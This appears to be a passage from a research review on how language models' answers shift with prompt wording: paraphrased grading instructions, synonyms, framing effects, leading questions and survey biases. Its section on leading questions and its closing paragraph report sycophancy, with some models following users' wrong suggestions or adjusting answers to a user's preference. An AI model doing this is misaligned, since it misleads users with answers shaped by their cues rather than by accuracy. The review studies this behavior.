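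The equivalence check is weaker. The embeddings of the different versions had an average similarity of 0.93, and human raters scored pairs of versions an average of 76 out of 100 on whether they required the same task. These scores are compatible with real differences in meaning, and the printed instructions contain some. In the general quality task, one version tells the model to consider helpfulness, accuracy, depth and creativity, among other things. Another lists coherence, informativeness and how well the answer meets the user's needs, and a third lists clarity, usefulness and suitability. A creative but rambling answer should do better under the first version than under the third. Agreement on this task averaged only 0.28.

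Other differences are smaller. The grader must decide whether a reply is "understandable" in one version and whether it is "clear and easy to comprehend" in another. A clumsy reply can be understandable without being easy to follow, so a careful grader might say yes to the first and no to the second.

Such differences can't explain all of the disagreement. The instructions for grading correctness all ask for nearly the same thing, that an answer include every key fact in a reference answer, yet agreement on that task averaged 0.47. In a test on one correctness dataset, the positions of four other models in the graders' rankings changed in 43 percent of comparisons between versions. But one model, GPT-oss-120B, kept an agreement of 0.85 on correctness, so large drops are not inevitable.

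Subasic and colleagues suggest that the models are pragmatically sensitive, meaning they respond to what a phrase implies as well as to its literal meaning. In their example, "clear and easy to comprehend" implies that comprehension can't be taken for granted, which leads the model to apply a stricter standard.

The study's human data count against the idea that the rewordings implied different grading standards. Ten people graded 650 items with the reworded instructions, and their agreement was 0.80. People are the usual experts on implicature, so they should have changed their grades too if the implication was strong enough to justify different grades. A model that changes its grades much more than people do is at best reading too much into the wording, and it may not be responding to an implicature at all.

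The human baseline has weaknesses, however. The same people saw several versions, so they may have noticed that the instructions meant the same thing and deliberately graded consistently. The paper's appendix labels one set of instructions as the user-study set, and the versions in that set are unusually similar. If people saw only that set, they had an easier test than the models. The study also did not measure how well people agree when the instructions stay fixed, though it cites earlier research in which paraphrasing lowered human agreement from 0.81 to 0.72. The 0.80 is the highest of the study's three chance-corrected figures for people, but even the lowest, 0.63, is well above the models' 0.40.

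An implicature should also push grades in a particular direction. If "easy to comprehend" implies a stricter standard, it should lower the share of yes answers in most models. Subasic and colleagues sorted their instructions by six features, such as formality and how they describe the grader's role, and found none that reliably raised agreement between models. This result doesn't support the pragmatic explanation, though it isn't a direct test of direction. A mixture of real differences in the instructions, borderline cases and spurious dependence fits the results better.

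### A combined design for "polish" and "rework"

A study of "polish" and "rework" could start by showing human writers a draft and a sample edit, either light or heavy, and asking each writer to type a request for an edit like it. Showing the edit instead of describing it keeps the researchers from suggesting a verb. If too few writers use either verb, the researchers could ask them to choose between the two, which can show whether the verbs differ but not how much each reveals about the edit a writer wants. A second group would read the requests and guess which edit each writer wanted. Human editors would then edit the drafts. Each editor would see a given draft only once, so none could notice that only the verb had changed.

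The models would edit each of 60 drafts ten times per verb under each of the following conditions, at the temperature users normally get.

| Condition | What a good assistant would do |
|---|---|
| "Polish" or "rework" alone | Make larger changes for "rework", if writers use the verbs as expected |
| Verb plus a neutral sentence | Respond as it does to the verb alone |
| Verb plus the exact edit wanted | Make the same edit for both verbs |
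| Verb that the website inserted at random | Make the same edit for both verbs, suited to a typical writer |

This comes to 4,800 edits per model. Another 1,200 would cover "please polish" and "polish" with an extra line break, neither of which should change the edit. A model that ignored all wording would pass these checks but fail on the two verbs alone. The same model would also read each request in separate sessions and describe the edit it calls for.

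Researchers could measure each edit by the share of words it changes and the number of sentences it moves. The ten runs show how much these measures vary by chance. Suppose the share of words the model changes is 40 percentage points higher for "rework" than for "polish", with or without the neutral sentence, and the gap falls to 5 points when the request states the exact edit. Most of the original gap is consistent with an inference about what the writer wanted, and the remaining 5 points are spurious dependence if they exceed the chance variation. If a gap of 25 points remained when the website inserted the verb, the model would be relying on a word it had been told was uninformative. The human editors should work under that condition too, since they might make the same mistake.

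A gap of 40 points could still be too large or too small for the difference in meaning between the verbs. To find out, the researchers could show the writers the model's edits for both verbs, without saying which was which. If most of the writers who typed "rework" preferred the edit made for "polish", the model would be responding too strongly to the verb.

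## What studies of language models have found

Published studies rarely combine that many controls, and they differ in what a model could infer from the wordings they compare. If a question has one right answer, a paraphrase shouldn't change the model's verdict, whatever it reveals about the person asking. If a prompt doesn't specify the task, a model might reasonably infer a different task from even a slight rewording. How a speaker describes a choice may also hint at which option they favor, even when the possible descriptions are logically equivalent.

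### Synonyms and sentence structure

*Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 23 models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on the original and reworded versions of three tests. Another model, Llama 3.3, did the rewording, either by replacing words with synonyms or by changing sentence structure, for example from active to passive. The tested models ran at a temperature of zero.

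| Test | Average loss, synonyms | Average loss, new sentence structure |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU: multiple-choice knowledge questions (accuracy, in points) | 7.72 | 1.64 |
| SQuAD: questions about a passage (overlap with the right answer, in points) | 3.38 | 2.72 |
| AMEGA: open questions about medical cases (score out of 50) | 1.25 | 0.54 |

Kostić and colleagues conclude that models rely more on surface patterns of words than on an abstract grasp of language. Their printed example suggests a simpler explanation for part of the drop in performance. A question asks which approach expresses the psychologist Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others. The answer is "hierarchy of needs", the name of his theory. The synonym version changes this to "ladder of necessities" and changes a wrong option, "expectancy-value", to "anticipation-benefit". Names don't have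 synonyms, so a student who had learned the theory by name would also find this version harder. Kostić and colleagues told Llama 3.3 to keep technical terms, but it evidently didn't always do so, and they don't report having people check the rewritten questions.

Damaged questions could also explain why larger models lost more on MMLU. The correlation between a model's size and its loss was 0.84, which Kostić and colleagues take as evidence that bigger models can be less robust. But a model that already scores near 25 percent, the score expected from guessing among four options, has little accuracy to lose. The smallest Llama model scored 25.7 percent and lost 0.9 points. Measured as a share of the lead over guessing, GPT-OSS-120b lost less than a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, about a fortieth of its size. GPT-OSS-120b scored 86.1 percent and lost 9.7 points, or 16 percent of its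 lead. The Llama model scored 58.0 percent and lost 7.0 points, or 21 percent.

The changes in sentence structure are a fairer test because they keep the same words. Speakers also seem to choose between many such structures based on which is easier to say, so the choice rarely reveals much. The loss of 1.6 points on MMLU is small, but what the new structure conveys can hardly justify it.

### How the answers are scored

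*Flaw or Artifact?* argues that most reported prompt sensitivity comes from the scoring, not the models. It covered seven models, including GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and six tests, with twelve prompt templates for each test.

Researchers often score multiple-choice tests by taking the option label with the highest next-token probability as the model's answer, without reading its reply. This can go wrong when a template asks for a sentence such as "I have chosen option B". The reply should then start with "I", so the probabilities of the option letters at that point are a poor guide to the model's answer.

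On a test of school science questions, this method put the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 between 25 and 90 percent depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another model checked the replies against the correct answers, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. Rankings of the four open models also became more stable, with the average correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92. Variation also fell for the older Llama 2, from 14 points to 2, so the stability is not limited to newer models.

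*Prompt Lottery* found that a model that grades answers can itself be sensitive to wording. Three students therefore marked 3,600 of the answers, and they mostly agreed with the grading model (kappa 0.92). But their marks also limit the paper's conclusion, because only 73 percent of questions got the same mark under all twelve templates, and only 52 percent did on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Some of this variation has causes other than wording, since the templates for the mathematics test also came with different worked examples. Still, better scoring removed most of the swings in average accuracy but did not make the answers to individual questions stable.

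In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models reworded questions from four tests of factual knowledge and mathematics. They kept a paraphrase only if one model classified it as asking for exactly the same information as the original and another classified each version as implying the other. Human annotators agreed on 92 to 98 percent of about 1,250 pairs. Average accuracy usually changed by no more than 5 points, but for up to 23 percent of questions, the result for the original wording differed from the most common result across all the wordings.

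Some of those changes were between a wrong answer and no attempt. On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, answers are graded as correct, incorrect or not attempted. GPT-3.5 got 9.1 percent of questions right with the original wording, and "correct" was the most common result for 6.8 percent. At most 15.9 percent of questions could therefore have switched to or from a correct answer. The result changed for 21.8 percent, so at least 5.9 percent must have switched between incorrect and not attempted.

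Imperfect paraphrases matter more for another of the study's figures, that up to 47 percent of questions got conflicting results across their wordings. If 5 percent of paraphrases changed the question's meaning and each question had five paraphrases, 23 percent of questions would have at least one bad paraphrase. Faghih and colleagues also turned off random sampling instead of measuring how much answers varied between repeated runs. Without sampling, a tiny shift in probability can flip an answer, so the flips show that wording changed many answers but not how much it shifted the model's probabilities.

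Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, offer a mathematical reason why paraphrases can have this effect. They treat a model as a function from a numerical representation of the prompt to the probability of the next token. Write *x* and *x*′ for the representations of two prompts with the same meaning, and *t* for a possible next token. For prompts that are close together,

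|log P(*t* | *x*′) − log P(*t* | *x*)| ≤ ‖gradient at *x*‖ × ‖*x*′ − *x*‖, approximately.

The gradient measures how steeply the log probability changes near *x*, and the last term is the distance between the prompts. If prompts with the same meaning are close together, the two probabilities must also be close. But Liu and Chu found that language models spread such prompts apart, so the limit on the difference is loose. A loose limit allows large differences but does not prove that they occur. Liu and Chu also found that this limit correlates strongly with an existing measure of prompt sensitivity.

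### "More", "less" and "equal"

In *More or Less Wrong*, Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi (2025) tested whether particular words make models err in the direction those words suggest, rather than in all directions. They wrote 300 pairs of arithmetic problems about two people, such as how many hours each spends on home maintenance. Six models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, had to say whether the second person's total was more than, less than or equal to the first's. Some prompts were neutral, some asked directly about one answer ("Did Person A spend more..."), and some included a remark such as "Person A often spends more".

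For each answer *y*, they calculated

DirErr(*y*) = cases where the model wrongly answers *y* ÷ cases where *y* is wrong.

The answer "more" is wrong for 213 of the 300 problems. With neutral wording, Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrongly answered "more" in 26 percent of these cases, and the smallest model, Qwen2.5-3B, did so in 93 percent. Adding the word "more" to the prompt increased this error in most models, and adding "less" or "equal" likewise shifted answers toward the added word. Models rarely answered "equal" by mistake with neutral wording, but did so in up to 94 percent of cases when the prompt included the word. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 were generally less affected than the smaller models.

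The materials aren't perfectly equivalent. A remark that someone often spends more adds a claim about that person, although the claim is irrelevant when the problem supplies the figures. The direct question asks about Person A, while the official answer describes how the second person compares with the first, so a model that answered the question as asked could compare them in the opposite direction and be marked wrong. This can't explain the errors toward "equal", because unequal totals are unequal in either order.

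Someone who asks whether two totals are equal may suspect that they are, but that doesn't change the sums, so the models' shift toward "equal" is a spurious dependence on wording. Asking models to reason before answering reduced the errors, especially when they could reason in ordinary text instead of a fixed format. Perhaps the cue word has the most influence when a model has to answer before doing the arithmetic.

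### Prompts that leave the task unclear

Unlike the arithmetic problems, many prompts in older studies do not make it clear what the model should do. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* compared ten minimal prompts with ten prompts that gave clear instructions, for each of seven tasks. It tested five models, each in a base version, which only continues text, and a version trained to follow instructions. On multiple-choice questions, accuracy varied by 20 to 30 percent across the minimal prompts and by 2 to 3 percent across the prompts with instructions.

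With minimal prompts, the models' written answers were often no more accurate than guessing. Given only a film review, a model might continue the review instead of saying whether it was positive. The researchers could still extract an answer by comparing the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next token. But these probabilities were often extremely small, so the comparison was weak evidence of how the model would classify the review.

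If a prompt contains only a review, a model can reasonably continue the review. Counting that as a mistake assumes the model should have inferred what the researchers wanted. Some variation in answers between minimal prompts could also be reasonable, because weak evidence can justify switching tasks when two are about equally likely. Ending the prompt with "Sentiment:" would be quite strong evidence that the writer wants a classification.

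An extra space isn't evidence for either task, though it may change a model's answer when the prompt fits both. Underspecification can therefore make a model more vulnerable to spurious dependence, but that dependence is still a fault. The spread across prompts that the study reports can't distinguish this fault from reasonable differences in interpretation. Researchers could investigate by asking people what task each minimal prompt sets. The models' variation would look like different readings if people's answers varied with the prompt in the same way, and more like error if people gave the same answer for every prompt.

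Clear instructions did not always help the base models, which did worse with them than with minimal prompts on a test of sorting news stories by topic. The results for base models are also weak evidence about assistants, which developers have trained to treat a prompt as a request. The instruction-trained versions were more accurate than the base models, by 6 to 21 percent for prompts with instructions and by 1 to 15 percent for minimal prompts.

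### A vote on who survives

A prompt can state the task clearly and still leave out facts that matter to the answer. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) asked 82 models from eleven families to vote for A or B in an imaginary election. Anyone who votes A survives, but those who vote B survive only if enough other people also vote B. Models chose B 4.3 percent of the time when the prompt emphasized the individual's survival and 68.8 percent of the time when it emphasized everyone's.

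Wang and Zhang call the prompts logically equivalent, but the printed texts differ in what they say.

| Information | Individual prompt | Collective prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Every living human must vote | Stated | Not stated |
| People who vote A survive | Stated | Stated only for a B majority |
| People who vote B die if too few do | Stated | Stated |
| Everyone survives if most vote B | Not stated | Stated |

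The individual prompt gives no reason to vote B. It describes A as safe and B as potentially fatal, and readers must work out for themselves what happens if B wins. The collective prompt explicitly states that a majority for B saves everyone. Wang and Zhang's table of outcomes shows the same results for both prompts only because it fills in what each leaves out. Kühberger's objection to the disease problem applies here too, since readers may be responding to a gap in the description instead of its tone.

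The gap isn't due to chance. Each model answered each prompt 20 times in separate sessions at a low temperature. The gap also varied widely by model family. Mistral's models went from never choosing B to always choosing it, while DeepSeek's went from choosing it 25 percent of the time to 35 percent, a change that was not statistically significant. But Wang and Zhang used only one text for each frame and tested no people, so they can't separate the effect of emphasis from that of missing information. A third prompt that stated every outcome would help separate the two.

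Reasoning may help models fill in what a prompt omits. The share of responses choosing B rose from 5.4 percent with the individual prompt to 81.1 percent with the collective one when no reasoning was visible, but only from 0.3 to 25.4 percent when it was. However, these figures may compare different models rather than the same models with and without reasoning.

### Gains and losses

*Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* used more than one text for each frame. Its four scenarios resemble the disease problem, with a safe option that keeps a third of what is at risk and a gamble that keeps all or nothing. Each scenario had a mirrored version in the opposite frame, and each original frame had two paraphrases. The models made 11,519 choices, all without using reasoning.

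When the models could not read further information, all six chose the safe option less often under loss wording than under gain wording. The difference ranged from 27 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 79 for Llama 4 Maverick, which chose the safe option 84 percent of the time under gain wording and 5 percent under loss wording. Paraphrasing a scenario without changing its frame also changed the difference by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model. A researcher who used only one text for each frame could therefore badly misjudge the size of the framing effect.

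Once GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o could read cards with more information, nearly all of the remaining difference in their choices came from one scenario, an outbreak in which "400 people will die for certain". GPT-4.1 chose the safe option there 73 percent of the time and GPT-4o 66 percent, compared with at least 96.7 percent in every other scenario. This may be because the scenario resembles a famous problem or because it mentions deaths. It also has the gap that Kühberger found in the disease problem.

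It is unclear whether describing both options in terms of losses gives listeners any reason to prefer the gamble. If not, the models' shifts are spurious. Even if speakers reveal a slight preference for the gamble this way, that could hardly justify Llama 4 Maverick's near-complete reversal.

The same study describes an October 2026 experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which seven models gave advice on high-stakes decisions. Stating a probability as a gain instead of a loss changed the type of advice in about a third of the matched sets of prompts. Most of these changes were to or from an uncertain answer rather than reversals, so a user may get firmer or more hesitant advice depending on how she states the odds.

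### Whether reasoning models resist framing

The study of information cards left out reasoning models because earlier work had found them largely unaffected by whether a choice was framed as a gain or a loss. That work, *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026), gave 20 models and 360 Americans choices between pairs of options with known odds. The reasoning models GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 usually chose the option with the higher average payoff. Conversational models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, did so less consistently.

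The loss frame in this study changes the options themselves, not just their description. In one version, the choice is between an 80 percent chance of winning 5,000 and a certain gain of 3,500. In the other, the same amounts are losses. Winning 3,500 leaves a person in a different position from losing it, so the two answers don't have to match.

The study's measure of consistency creates a further problem. Let *G* be how often a model takes the gamble when the amounts are gains, and *L* how often it does so when they are losses. Its consistency on that pair is

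1 − |*G* − (1 − *L*)|.

The score is highest when the choice reverses completely. A model that goes by average payoff gets a perfect score, because the gamble averages 4,000 against a sure 3,500, so the model gambles on the gain and takes the sure loss. So does someone who takes the sure gain and gambles on the loss (*G* = 0 and *L* = 1), which is the pattern prospect theory predicts. Someone who dislikes risk and takes the sure option both times scores zero. A high score therefore doesn't show that a model resists the framing effect.

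Ge and colleagues' test of order is more informative. They switched which option came first, and the order gave no information about the payoffs. The reasoning models hardly changed their choices, while the conversational models often did. People behaved much more like the reasoning models, though averaging across people can hide changes by individuals. In comparisons of related open models, training in mathematical reasoning seemed to account for most of the difference between the two groups. This is decent evidence that such training reduces at least one kind of spurious dependence.

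### Questions that suggest an answer

Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Framing QA*, tested nine open models on questions about law, finance and medicine whose wording suggests an answer. In one case, somebody wants to bring a small claims action against a national chain whose local branch has closed. The model might have to answer "Is this a courts question?", "Is this a consumer question?" or "This is not a courts question, correct?"

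On average, the models answered 52 to 61 percent of the yes-or-no questions correctly, but no model answered every question correctly for any case. Getting every question right is a strict standard because each case had about 63 questions. Even a model that was right 95 percent of the time, with random errors, would meet it in only about 4 percent of cases. Kim and colleagues account for this and find that errors cluster in particular cases.

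These questions also differ in literal meaning, so they aren't rewordings of each other. Asking whether a case concerns courts is different from asking whether it concerns consumers, and here the official answers differ. Some of those answers are debatable. The dispute with the chain is officially not a consumer question, although the benchmark's definition of that category includes small claims about quality of service. Answering "no" to "This is not a courts question, correct?" can mean either that the statement is wrong or that the case isn't about courts.

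The multiple-choice questions are a better test because the correct option stays the same whichever option the question names. The table shows accuracy on questions that named an option without giving a reason for it.

| Model | Right option named | Wrong option named |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 87.9% | 27.5% |
| Mistral 24B | 73.7% | 54.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 89.5% | 29.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 81.6% | 47.7% |
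| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.4% | 34.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.3% | 61.0% |

The models scored between 55 and 62 percent when the question was worded neutrally. They were often unsure, so moving somewhat toward the user's suggestion may be reasonable if users tend to be right. But the three smallest models in the table followed suggestions so readily that they scored far below their neutral scores when the suggestion was wrong. The largest model in each family relied on suggestions much less.

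Kim and colleagues also conclude that a misleading reason does little harm unless the question itself suggests the wrong answer. Their printed templates don't support this well, because when the reason points to a wrong option, the question still names the right one. This would explain why the models did better on these questions than on neutral ones.

The benchmark's robot tasks include instructions that differ more plainly in meaning. A simulated robot is told to put a candle and other things on a table, either "for decoration" or "for clearing the table". The second version contradicts itself, so a robot that hesitates over it may be interpreting it correctly. On average, the robot completed 55 percent of a task when the stated purpose fit the instruction and 52 percent when it didn't.

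### Survey questions put to models and people

People tend to agree with survey statements whatever they say, which survey researchers call acquiescence bias. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, cites an estimate that the effect is around 10 percent. In 2024, Lindia Tjuatja and colleagues tested models for this and four other human survey biases. According to Braun, they found that wording affected the models' answers, but not in a consistent pattern. Braun suggests that their method may have added noise because they turned neutral questions into ones like "Wouldn't you say...?", where it isn't always clear what "yes" means.

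Braun gave five models questions about legal texts, each with two possible answers. A neutral version might ask whether a contract clause is valid or void. Other versions asked whether it is valid, whether the model agrees that it is valid, or whether the model disagrees. The table shows how often the models chose the first answer, such as "valid", on the English questions. Replying "no" to the "disagree" version counts as choosing the first answer.

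| Model | Neutral | Yes or no | "Do you agree...?" | "Do you disagree...?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 59% | 67% | 41% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 80% | 38% | 42% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88% | 71% | 75% | 47% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52% | 37% | 38% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 37% | 42% | 43% |

Braun's counts do not seem to support the paper's conclusion that, in English, models are biased toward saying "no" whether it signals agreement or disagreement. A consistent model would reply "no" to the "disagree" version as often as it chose the first answer in the neutral version, and all five models said "no" less often than that. Braun instead compared these replies with how often the models had chosen the second answer, which made "no" look more common than expected in four of the five.

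Every rewording made all the models less likely to endorse the first answer, moving them away from the claim in the question, whereas people tend to move toward it. Part of this shift may be a preference for whichever option comes first, because the neutral version always listed that answer first. Braun found no clear pattern in German or Polish. No people answered these questions, so the comparison with people relies on older surveys, many of which asked questions about opinions or personality that have no correct answer.

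When people and models have taken the same test, changes in wording or order have more often affected the models. In *Prompt Lottery*, rewording the grading instructions changed models' grades more than people's, and the order of Ge and colleagues' options affected conversational models more than people. In the information-card study, when students opened at most one card, they chose the safe option 19 percentage points less often in loss scenarios than in gain scenarios. Every model had a larger gap without cards, but the sizes aren't comparable because the students saw different topics in each frame and always saw the gain scenarios first.

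In other cases, people respond more than models do. In the block-building game with two speakers, people's confidence fell further than any model's when the less reliable speaker left out details. A model can therefore change its answer when an option moves up a list, which people mostly don't do, and still give less weight than people do to who is speaking.

### Results on newer models

The newest models that these studies report testing, such as GPT-5.1, date from late 2025, so the results don't establish how sensitive the strongest current models are to wording. Tests of sycophancy on 2026 models give mixed evidence. In Isley and colleagues' study, the recent models judged users no more kindly in personal conflicts when the users told the story themselves. But Parikh found that GPT-5.6 Luna still responded to the form of a question in ways that the user's preference couldn't explain.
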